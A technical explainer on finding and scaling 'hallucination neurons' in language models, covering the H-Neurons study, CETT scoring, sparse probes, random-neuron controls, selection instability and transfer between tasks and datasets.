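# Neuron-level interventions against hallucination in language models

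## Neurons, hallucinations and interventions during generation

Neuron-level intervention changes what a language model writes by altering the activity of selected neurons while the model generates text. When used against hallucination, it aims to make the model state fewer falsehoods. It involves no retraining, only a short piece of code that adjusts some of the numbers the model computes before producing each word. The best-known study of this kind is *H-Neurons*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinated answers.

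### How a model computes the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is commonly called the residual stream, as in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

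Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Its attention heads, 32 of them per layer in a model such as LLaMA-7B, bring in information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately. In the models that Gao and colleagues studied, the feed-forward layer computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

h = W_down z

Here x is the vector at one token, the three W's are weight matrices learned in training, σ is a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first line turns x into a longer vector, z. The second line, the down-projection, turns z back into a vector of the original length, which the model adds to the residual stream.

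A neuron is one entry of z, and its activation is the value of that entry at a given token. Each neuron owns one column of W_down. Writing w_j for the column of neuron j, the layer's output is the sum

h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + z_3 w_3 + …

The columns stay the same for any text while the activations change with every token, so a single neuron can only push the residual stream along one fixed line, by a larger or smaller amount. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

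### Changing an activation, and the alternatives

Between the two equations, z sits in memory as an ordinary array. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can attach a function at that point which reads the array, changes chosen entries and hands it on to the down-projection. Gao and colleagues multiply the activation of each selected neuron by a scaling factor α between 0 and 3. The direct effect of scaling one neuron is to change the layer's output by

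(α − 1) z_j w_j

With α = 0 the neuron contributes nothing, with α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 2 its contribution doubles. Later layers then compute from the altered residual stream, so the total effect on the next token can be quite different from the change's direct effect. The code applies the change at every token. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early shift in probability can lead to a different answer.

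If α is constant, multiplying the column w_j by α once and saving the edited model gives exactly the same result as intervening during generation. Intervening during generation is necessary when the choice of neurons or the strength depends on the input.

Interventions can also target attention heads. A head outputs a vector, so editing it requires a direction as well as a strength. Li and colleagues add a fixed vector to the output of selected heads. This vector points from the average activation on false answers towards the average on true ones. Researchers also change a model's behaviour by adding a steering direction, a vector spread over many neurons, to its activations. A fixed added vector acts at every token, whereas scaling a neuron has no effect at tokens where its activation is zero.

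The remaining target is the sparse-autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern, called a feature, spans many neurons, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that features are better units of analysis than neurons. Some papers call features "neurons", which can be confusing because editing one feature changes many neurons in the sense used here.

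### Correct, wrong and abstained replies

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported but presented as true. A reply to a factual question can be correct, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Only wrong replies are hallucinations. Accuracy is the share of all questions that get a correct reply, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get a wrong one. The error rate among attempted answers is the share of replies that are wrong when abstentions are excluded.

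These rates need not move together. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, and that two imaginary interventions change how often it abstains:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 44.4% |
| More abstentions | 42 | 35 | 23 | 42% | 35% | 45.5% |
| Fewer abstentions | 56 | 42 | 2 | 56% | 42% | 42.9% |

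The intervention that adds abstentions lowers the hallucination rate, but it also lowers accuracy and slightly raises the share of answers that are false. The intervention that removes abstentions has the opposite effect on all three rates. Either intervention can look like a success or a failure, depending on which rate is reported.

Li and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The benchmark counts the reply "I have no comment" as truthful, so its main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness to keep a model from scoring well by declining to answer. When they applied the method to Vicuna, an early open chat model, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness shows that informativeness fell from about 93% to about 84%.

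Gao and colleagues excluded "I don't know" replies from the wrong answers they used to select neurons. Cavus and colleagues retested the same idea but counted any explicit refusal as incorrect. Under that rule, an intervention that changed every false answer to "I don't know" would show no gain.

### Probes, AUROC and random controls

Researchers usually train a probe to find promising targets. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They collect answers, label each one true or false, record the activations, and fit a weight to each activation value so that the weighted sum separates true answers from false ones. Then they test the probe on answers that were not used to fit it. Li and colleagues fitted one probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, though many did no better than chance (50%).

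A detector's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "probably true" and "probably hallucinated". A common alternative that needs no cut-off is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For probes on a handful of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues report 0.974 on biomedical questions but 0.628 on questions that people had typed into a search engine, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

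A high score is also hard to interpret without a control. Gao and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In Mistral-7B, probes on the selected neurons identified hallucinated answers to questions about invented things with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for probes on the random neurons. On ordinary trivia, the figures were 78.4% and 61.7%. The selected neurons carry extra information, but much of the signal is also present in randomly chosen neurons.

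Interventions need the same check, since disturbing any neurons may change a model's answers. When Cavus and colleagues set nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half of that drop. Their significance test compared the intervention with the unmodified model rather than with the random neurons, so it does not establish whether the remaining one-point difference is real. For future work, they propose a stricter control using neurons whose activity closely tracks that of the selected ones.

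Even a probe that passes its controls shows only that activations and behaviour are correlated. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a question names an obscure person. Models get such questions wrong more often, so the neuron predicts errors, but silencing it would not supply the missing fact. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that some truth probes fail on sentences as simple as negations, which suggests that those probes had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

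*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a direction that predicts truthfulness well can work poorly for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along most of the subject-specific truth directions improved the model's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, while steering along a general truth direction shared across subjects made it worse. The general direction may still be good enough for monitoring. Even the helpful directions mainly increased the model's confidence in answers it already had right.

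A successful edit at one place in the network does not show that the behaviour resides there, or that the place is the best one to edit, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with the method of Li and colleagues. With the original shift, editing the 16 heads selected by the probes clearly worked better than editing random sets of 16. When they instead optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the effect of fine-tuning for truthfulness that was not restricted to particular heads, and none of the five heads had scored well on the probes. A location can therefore outperform random controls just because the chosen edit happens to suit it.

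### Two predecessors

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) first proposed that a few neurons govern a factual statement, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They had BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __", raised each neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps, and added up the effect on the probability of the right word. This identified about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero cut that probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that the same procedure also isolates neurons for grammatical number, and that suppressing those neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. They call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification". In a replication in *Darkness Visible*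 (2026), zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right word by 8 percentage points. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) supports a narrower version of the idea. It describes single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that are each tied to one person or place. Multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative factor makes the model much less able to recall facts about that person or place and barely affects its recall about others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) presents H-neurons as an extension of this line of work from particular facts to hallucination in general.

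Inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a probe to find attention heads and then shifts their activations while the model writes. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, it raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA-7B itself, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 31.2% when the shift was in a random direction. Gains on other tests were smaller. The score on Natural Questions rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, and that test only measured whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false alternative. Later methods adapted this approach. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that using one strength for every reply can spoil answers that were already correct, and reports higher TruthfulQA scores from adjusting the strength to each case. *REAL* (2025) chooses the heads differently and raises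 truthfulness on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.5% to 80.6%, although informativeness rises from 25.8% to only 39.8%.

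## How hallucination-associated neurons are found, and how far the selection holds

Gao and colleagues fit a single probe to all of a model's neurons at once, whereas inference-time intervention fits a separate probe to each attention head. A penalty drives almost every weight in the single probe to zero, and the few neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-neurons. Every experiment that suppresses or amplifies H-neurons starts from this selection.

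### Collecting answers that are always right or always wrong

The training data come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues have the model answer each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, where each token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, so the replies can differ. They keep a question only if all ten replies are correct, or if all ten are wrong and none is "I don't know". This gives 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated examples.

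The filter removes questions that the model sometimes gets right by luck. It probably also sharpens the contrast between well-known and obscure subjects, which would make the method more likely to select neurons that merely respond to obscure names.

Most tokens in a reply are filler. In "The answer is Dublin", only "Dublin" can be true or false. Gao and colleagues therefore use OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the tokens that state the answer in each reply, and they treat these separately from the rest.

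### Scoring each neuron's contribution with CETT

A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence, because a large activation has little effect if the neuron's column in the down-projection is short. Gao and colleagues therefore use a score named CETT, which divides the length of the vector that one neuron adds by the length of the layer's whole output. For neuron j at token t,

CETT_j,t = |z_j,t| ‖w_j‖ / ‖h_t‖

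where z_j,t is the activation, w_j is the neuron's column, h_t is the layer's output and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Suppose that the activation is 1.5, the column has length 0.8 and the layer's output has length 20. The neuron then adds a vector of length 1.2, and its CETT is 1.2 / 20 = 0.06. If the answer has a second token, at which the neuron scores 0.02, its score for the whole answer is the average, 0.04. Each neuron also gets a second average over the remaining tokens.

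CETT ignores sign, so an activation of −1.5 would get the same score of 0.06, although it pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The score also measures only a neuron's direct contribution to one layer's output, so a neuron can score highly without having much effect on the answer.

Gao and colleagues took CETT from a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues on activation functions, but do not spell out the name. It probably stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", the error from leaving out a layer's weakest neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* expands it as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and uses a different formula, which keeps the sign of the activation and does not divide by the layer's output. The neuron in the example would score 1.2 under this formula. Results from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

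### Fitting the sparse probe

Each reply supplies two training examples for the probe: the scores of all neurons averaged over the answer tokens, and their scores averaged over the other tokens. The text of the paper assigns these labels:

| Reply | Answer tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the right-hand column exclude neurons that are active throughout a hallucinated reply. A neuron gets a high weight only if it contributes more at the answer than in the rest of the reply, and more when the answer is false than when it is true.

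The paper's equation gives the label 1 to the answer tokens of correct replies and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper later interprets label 1 as hallucination and selects neurons with positive weights. Anyone who reimplements the method from the equation alone would select neurons that predict correct answers instead of hallucinations.

The probe itself is a logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the scores, s = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + …, and converts it into a probability of hallucination, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training chooses the weights θ that minimise

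−Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The first sum runs over the training examples and is small when the probabilities match the labels y. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of a weight's absolute value, however small the weight is. A neuron gets a non-zero weight only if moving its weight away from zero reduces the first sum by more than it increases the penalty, and for most neurons it does not.

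With one reply per question, there are 4,000 training examples, while even Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons. With so many more features than examples, many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, so the choice among them depends heavily on the penalty.

Gao and colleagues try a range of values for λ and keep the one that maximizes the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out replies and the model's performance on TriviaQA while the selected neurons are suppressed. They include TriviaQA performance to exclude neurons that the model needs for ordinary language. The outcome of an intervention therefore helps determine which neurons count as H-neurons. This means TriviaQA performance under suppression is not an independent test of the selected set, since a set that damaged it was less likely to be chosen.

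The paper first defines H-neurons as those with non-zero weights, but later restricts the term to those with positive weights when it discusses interventions. Cavus and colleagues keep every neuron with a non-zero weight in their retest, so their sets may include neurons that contribute more to correct answers than to false ones.

### Detection in six models

To test the probe, Gao and colleagues sample one reply to each question and keep equal numbers of correct and hallucinated replies, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They train the probe only on TriviaQA but also test it on NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and their own set of questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, followed by the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

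| Model | Selected neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
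| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The well-known figure of "less than 0.1%" is a loose upper limit, since the largest share of neurons selected in any of these models is 0.035%. In Gemma-3-4B, the share is 0.01%, or about 35 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and its probe uses about nine of them. Mistral-7B has the same dimensions, but its probe uses about 160. The share is 0.018% in Gemma-3-27B and about 0.001% in Mistral-Small and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

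On the three sets of real questions, probes using the selected neurons were more accurate than probes using random ones in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy falls when a probe trained on TriviaQA is tested on other questions, but it stays above chance. Even the best probes still make many errors; a probe with 70% accuracy on a balanced test, for example, misjudges three in ten replies.

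Results on invented things vary far more. Four models score above 86%, but Llama-3.1-8B scores 43.1%, below both the score for its random neurons and the 50% expected by chance. A badly placed cut-off alone cannot explain this, because a detector that gives every reply the same label still scores 50% on a balanced test. To score lower, the probe must have flagged faithful replies more often than hallucinated ones. Gao and colleagues nevertheless say the advantage over random neurons holds in all models and settings. The high scores may partly reflect the easier task of distinguishing answers from refusals, since a faithful reply to a question about a non-existent medicine presumably says that the medicine is unknown. This would explain why random neurons in Mistral-7B reach 80.9%.

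Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with a fixed penalty and got nine neurons rather than about 35. Their TriviaQA probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open. The original figures for the same model are 77%, 71% and 71%, so detection replicates reasonably well with about a quarter of the neurons. They also claim to exceed the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare the margin of AUROC over 0.5 with the margin of accuracy over random neurons, which are different quantities. Because they count refusals as incorrect, the "hallucinated" class can also include questions that the model always declined to answer.

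### Why the penalty picks arbitrary neurons

The neurons selected by a working probe may not be the only ones that would work. Cavus and colleagues compared each H-neuron they found in Gemma 3 4B with all the neurons the probe had left out. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 H-neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one of those neurons, and the highest correlation was 0.97.

An L1 penalty handles groups of neurons with highly correlated scores badly, as Zou and Hastie showed in 2005. If two neurons have identical scores in every reply, their effect on the probe's output depends only on the sum of their weights. With a best sum of 2, the probe can give them weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. All three fit the data equally well and incur the same penalty, 2λ, so the objective doesn't favour any of them. When the scores are only nearly identical, a slight advantage in the sample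 is enough to give one neuron all the weight and the other none. The selected neuron then represents a group, and a different sample might have selected another member.

An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. Weights of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 4, while weights of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, so the probe spreads weight evenly across similar neurons. Comparing the two penalties therefore shows how much the choice of neurons depends on the method. Cavus and colleagues ranked all neurons by their L2 weights and took as many from the top as the L1 probe had selected. One of the ten L1 neurons appeared in the L2 list on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ, and none of four on NQ-Open.

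They also refitted the L1 probe five times on resampled training data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. At 0.47, two sets of equal size share a little under two-thirds of their neurons. That is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 candidates, but a rerun still replaces about a third of the set. Cavus and colleagues treat values below 0.7 as a warning sign, though they call this threshold a rule of thumb.

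*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found similar instability in five other models, with an average overlap of 0.467 between fits with different random seeds. The selection also depends on the prompt. When models had to reason step by step before answering general-knowledge questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Detection stayed about as good, with an average AUROC across all tasks of 0.806 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.783 for direct answers.

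Because the choice among near-duplicate neurons is arbitrary, suppressing the selected one may leave the others active. A weak effect from suppressing one selected set therefore does not rule out a stronger effect from suppressing the whole group.

### Random neurons can do as well

If many neurons carry the same information, a large enough random sample should contain it. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues tested this on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), using three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. Working one layer at a time, they took the activations where the answer begins and ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated correct from hallucinated answers. They compared probes on the top-ranked neurons with probes on random neurons from the same layer.

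The top-ranked neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons, random sets did as well. Probes on a few hundred neurons outperformed probes on the entire layer, perhaps because a probe with over 10,000 inputs fits more of the noise in its training data. The table shows AUROC for each model's best layer. The last column is this report's own calculation, based on the paper's counts of hallucinated answers in each dataset. It shows the AUROC a detector would get if it only recognised which dataset a question came from.

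| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The last column matters because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B answered 74% of the questions in a medical licensing exam wrongly, but under 5% of those in a set generated automatically from research papers. A probe can score 0.77 on this mixture by recognising the kind of question, without any information about whether a particular answer is true. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the selected neurons barely improve on that score, and their probes for individual exam datasets scored only about 0.6. A probe can probably recognise the kind of question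 from any few hundred neurons, so the match between random and selected neurons is weak evidence about hallucination in these two models. The match is stronger evidence for Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe does much better than recognising the dataset would allow and scores between 0.79 and 0.97 on each dataset separately.

The finding is compatible with the large advantage over random neurons that Gao and colleagues report. Most of their sets are small, with about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 in Gemma-3-4B, and Vankadaru and colleagues also found that selection helps in that range. The Mistral-7B set, with about 160 neurons, lies in between. Gao and colleagues also drew their random neurons from the whole network rather than from the most informative layer.

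The number of neurons a sparse probe selects depends partly on the setup. When Vankadaru and colleagues fitted an L1 probe to a single layer, it kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer. It detected hallucinations about as well as 500 random neurons did, slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the other two. Their pool had about 21,000 answers per model. The first term of the training objective is a sum over examples, so with more data, a given penalty has less effect and the probe keeps more neurons. Neither nine nor 3,806 is therefore a reliable count of the neurons involved in hallucination.

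The choice of score also changes which neurons are selected. Vankadaru and colleagues compared CETT with a simpler measure, the output of the gate before the up-projection multiplies it. Probes on the two measures had nearly the same AUROC, but only one to four neurons ranked in the top 50 under both. The top-ranked neurons also differed almost completely between token positions, although the overall pattern of activity across examples was similar.

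### Transfer between subjects and between tasks

Gao and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia also works on search-engine and biomedical questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports much weaker transfer between tasks. It covers five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks: general trivia, picking the correct legal holding of a case, judging the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgement, and spotting vulnerable code. The researchers trained a sparse probe on each task and tested it on all six. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the other tasks. The table gives the average over the five models.

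| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

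The paper concludes that different fields of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but its tasks also differ in format. The trivia task requires a short free answer, while in the financial, moral and code tasks the model chooses one of two or three labels. A wrong sentiment label is an error, but a very different one from a fluent statement of a false fact. The probes transfer well only between law and science. The paper attributes this to shared logical reasoning, but these are also the only two multiple-choice tasks, so the probes may share neurons that respond to that format.

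Some transfers scored well below chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The paper takes this as evidence of opposed mechanisms, but there is a simpler possible explanation. If a model errs mostly when it answers "yes" in one task and mostly when it answers "no" in another, a probe that detects the answer "yes" in the first task will rank answers the wrong way round in the second. Small test sets also make individual scores noisy. One trivia probe scored 0.876 on moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, better than the 0.805 of the probe trained on that task, but the test had only 26 answers. The average gap of 0.22 is much more reliable than any single score, because it appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.16 to 0.29.

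Results within medicine also suggest that transfer depends on the kind of question as much as on the subject. Vankadaru and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of medical exam questions scored 0.762 on another. A probe trained on expert-labelled questions about research papers scored 0.834 on its own dataset but only 0.54 to 0.56 on the two exam sets.

Like Gao and colleagues, Cavus and colleagues used only short factual questions. Every transfer between their three datasets gave an AUROC above chance. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ probe transferred worst, scoring 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. It still ranked hallucinated answers somewhat higher than correct ones, but at its original cut-off its balanced accuracy on both datasets was 50%, no better than guessing. Anyone using it as a detector on a new dataset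 would have to find a new cut-off with labelled answers from that dataset.

A probe can transfer well to another dataset even when the two datasets select different neurons. The NQ-Open and BioASQ sets had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. This is consistent with each fit selecting different members from groups of similar neurons. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. One of them, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, also appeared in the BioASQ set for MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Neurons that recur across sets are natural candidates for single-neuron interventions, which Cavus and colleagues did not carry out.

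### Selecting neurons for citation errors

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for differences within a single bibliographic reference. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references from memory on 50 computer science topics, then checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a catalogue of scholarly works and the web. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%.

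For each field, they first trained probes on the model's residual stream rather than on its neurons. Each probe scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on its own field when tested on topics absent from training, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other four fields. A probe for false titles is almost useless for detecting false author names a few tokens later. One likely reason is that names, years and identifiers are very different kinds of token, so the probes may be learning which names or years tend to be wrong. The probe for years worked best in layer 2 of 64, where the residual stream still mostly reflects the token itself.

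Chen and colleagues then selected neurons for each field from CETT scores, with two safeguards against arbitrary choices. The first is the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties:

α [ r Σ|w_j| + ((1 − r) / 2) Σ w_j² ]

Here α sets the overall strength of the penalty and r, which was fixed at 0.8, sets the balance between its L1 and L2 parts. For two identical neurons with a total weight of 2, putting all the weight on one gives a penalty of (0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 4)α = 2.0α, while splitting it evenly gives (0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2)α = 1.8α. The even split now has the smaller penalty, so similar neurons tend to be selected together, and the L1 part still removes most of the rest.

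The second safeguard, stability selection, repeats the fit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only neurons that recur. Chen and colleagues drew 20 subsets, each half the size of the data, and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. They then dropped any neurons without positive weights.

Stability selection and the elastic net solve different problems and work better together. With a plain L1 penalty, stability selection can discard a real signal, because two near-identical neurons may each be selected in only about half of the fits, which leaves both below the 60% threshold. The elastic net selects both in most fits, so both are kept. Without stability selection, the elastic net would still keep groups of similar neurons together, but it would also select neurons whose weight depends on one particular sample.

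Chen and colleagues cite a mathematical limit on how many neurons should pass by accident. If an average fit selects q of p candidates and the threshold is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With π = 0.6 and the model's 1,769,472 neurons, this stays below one as long as an average fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons. The limit assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be picked, which may not hold when neurons are correlated. Chen and colleagues also ran a check that does not need this assumption. They shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, and no neuron passed the threshold. Neither check rules out that other neurons carry the same information, so the problem Vankadaru and colleagues raise applies here too.

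The procedure kept 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. About 60% of the author neurons are in the middle third of the network, and two-thirds of the DOI neurons are in the first third. The largest shares of the title and year neurons are in the last third.

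## Scaling a fixed set of neurons and its effect on compliance

The simplest way to intervene on H-neurons is to multiply all their activations by the same factor α. Gao and colleagues do this at every token and for every prompt, with values of α between 0 and 3. Suppression can at most remove a neuron's normal contribution (α = 0), whereas amplification can add up to twice that contribution (α = 3). A comparison between the two ends of the range therefore reflects amplification more than suppression, although suppression is supposed to be what reduces hallucination.

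### How a neuron's contribution grows with α

Scaling neuron j changes the layer's output from h to h + (α − 1) z_j w_j. The neuron's CETT, the length of its contribution relative to that of the output, becomes

CETT(α) = α ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h + (α − 1) z_j w_j‖

The numerator is exactly proportional to α. The denominator hardly changes as long as the neuron supplies only a small part of the layer's output, so

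CETT(α) ≈ α × CETT(1)

A neuron that adds a vector of length 1.2 to a layer output of length 20 has a CETT of 0.06, so the approximation predicts 0.18 at α = 3. Scaling increases the length of the neuron's contribution by 2.4, to 3.6, and the exact CETT depends on the contribution's direction. If it is perpendicular to the original output, the new output has length √(20² + 2.4²) ≈ 20.14 and the CETT is 0.179. If it points the same way as the original output, the new length is 22.4 and the CETT is 0.161. If it points the opposite way, the new length is 17.6 and the CETT is 0.205. For a neuron with a CETT of 0.01, the approximation's error at α = 3 is at most about 2%.

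The approximation gets worse when several neurons in one layer change together. Suppose five neurons like the one above all contribute in the same direction as the layer's output. Together they add a vector of length 6, and α = 3 adds another 12, so the output grows from 20 to 32. Each neuron's CETT is then 3.6 / 32 = 0.11, well below 0.18. Scaling a neuron in layer 5 also changes the input to layer 20, so a selected neuron there may have a different activation even before the code multiplies it. Models also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, and Gemma 3 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream. Enlarging one contribution therefore shrinks the others. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post on neurons in Gemma-2-2B, reports that estimates based on a first-order approximation become too high at larger scales for these reasons.

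Behaviour may not change linearly even when a neuron's contribution does. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a reply stays the same until another token becomes more probable than the original choice. A tiny change can flip the answer to a question when the top two tokens are almost equally probable, while other answers stay the same at every α in the range.

### A constant factor is a small weight edit

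Let D be a diagonal matrix with α in the positions of the selected neurons and 1 everywhere else. Scaling the activations means replacing z with D z, and

h = W_down (D z) = (W_down D) z

The product W_down D is the original down-projection with the selected columns multiplied by α. If a neuron's activation is 5, its column is (0.2, −0.4) and α = 3, scaling the activation gives 15 × (0.2, −0.4) and scaling the column gives 5 × (0.6, −1.2), both of which equal (3, −6). Apart from rounding, the two models produce the same probabilities for any text. Multiplying row j of W_up by α would also work, because z_j is proportional to that row's output, but multiplying a row of W_gate would not, because its output passes through the non-linear function σ.

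In Gemma 3 4B, each column has 2,560 entries, so scaling 38 neurons amounts to changing 97,280 of roughly four billion weights, or about 0.002%. Setting α to 0 is the same as deleting the neurons. Scaling the neurons in code during generation, rather than editing the weights, makes it easier to try different values of α and to switch the change off.

### Four tests of compliance

Gao and colleagues tested the scaled models on four benchmarks and calculated a compliance rate for each. Compliance means something different every time.

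FalseQA contains questions with a false premise, such as "Where do whales lay their eggs?" GPT-4o judges whether the model's reply corrects the premise, and a reply that answers without correcting it counts as compliant. This test comes closest to measuring hallucination, because a reply that describes where whales lay eggs is false. However, GPT-4o checks only the premise, so a reply that corrects it and then invents an explanation still counts as resisting.

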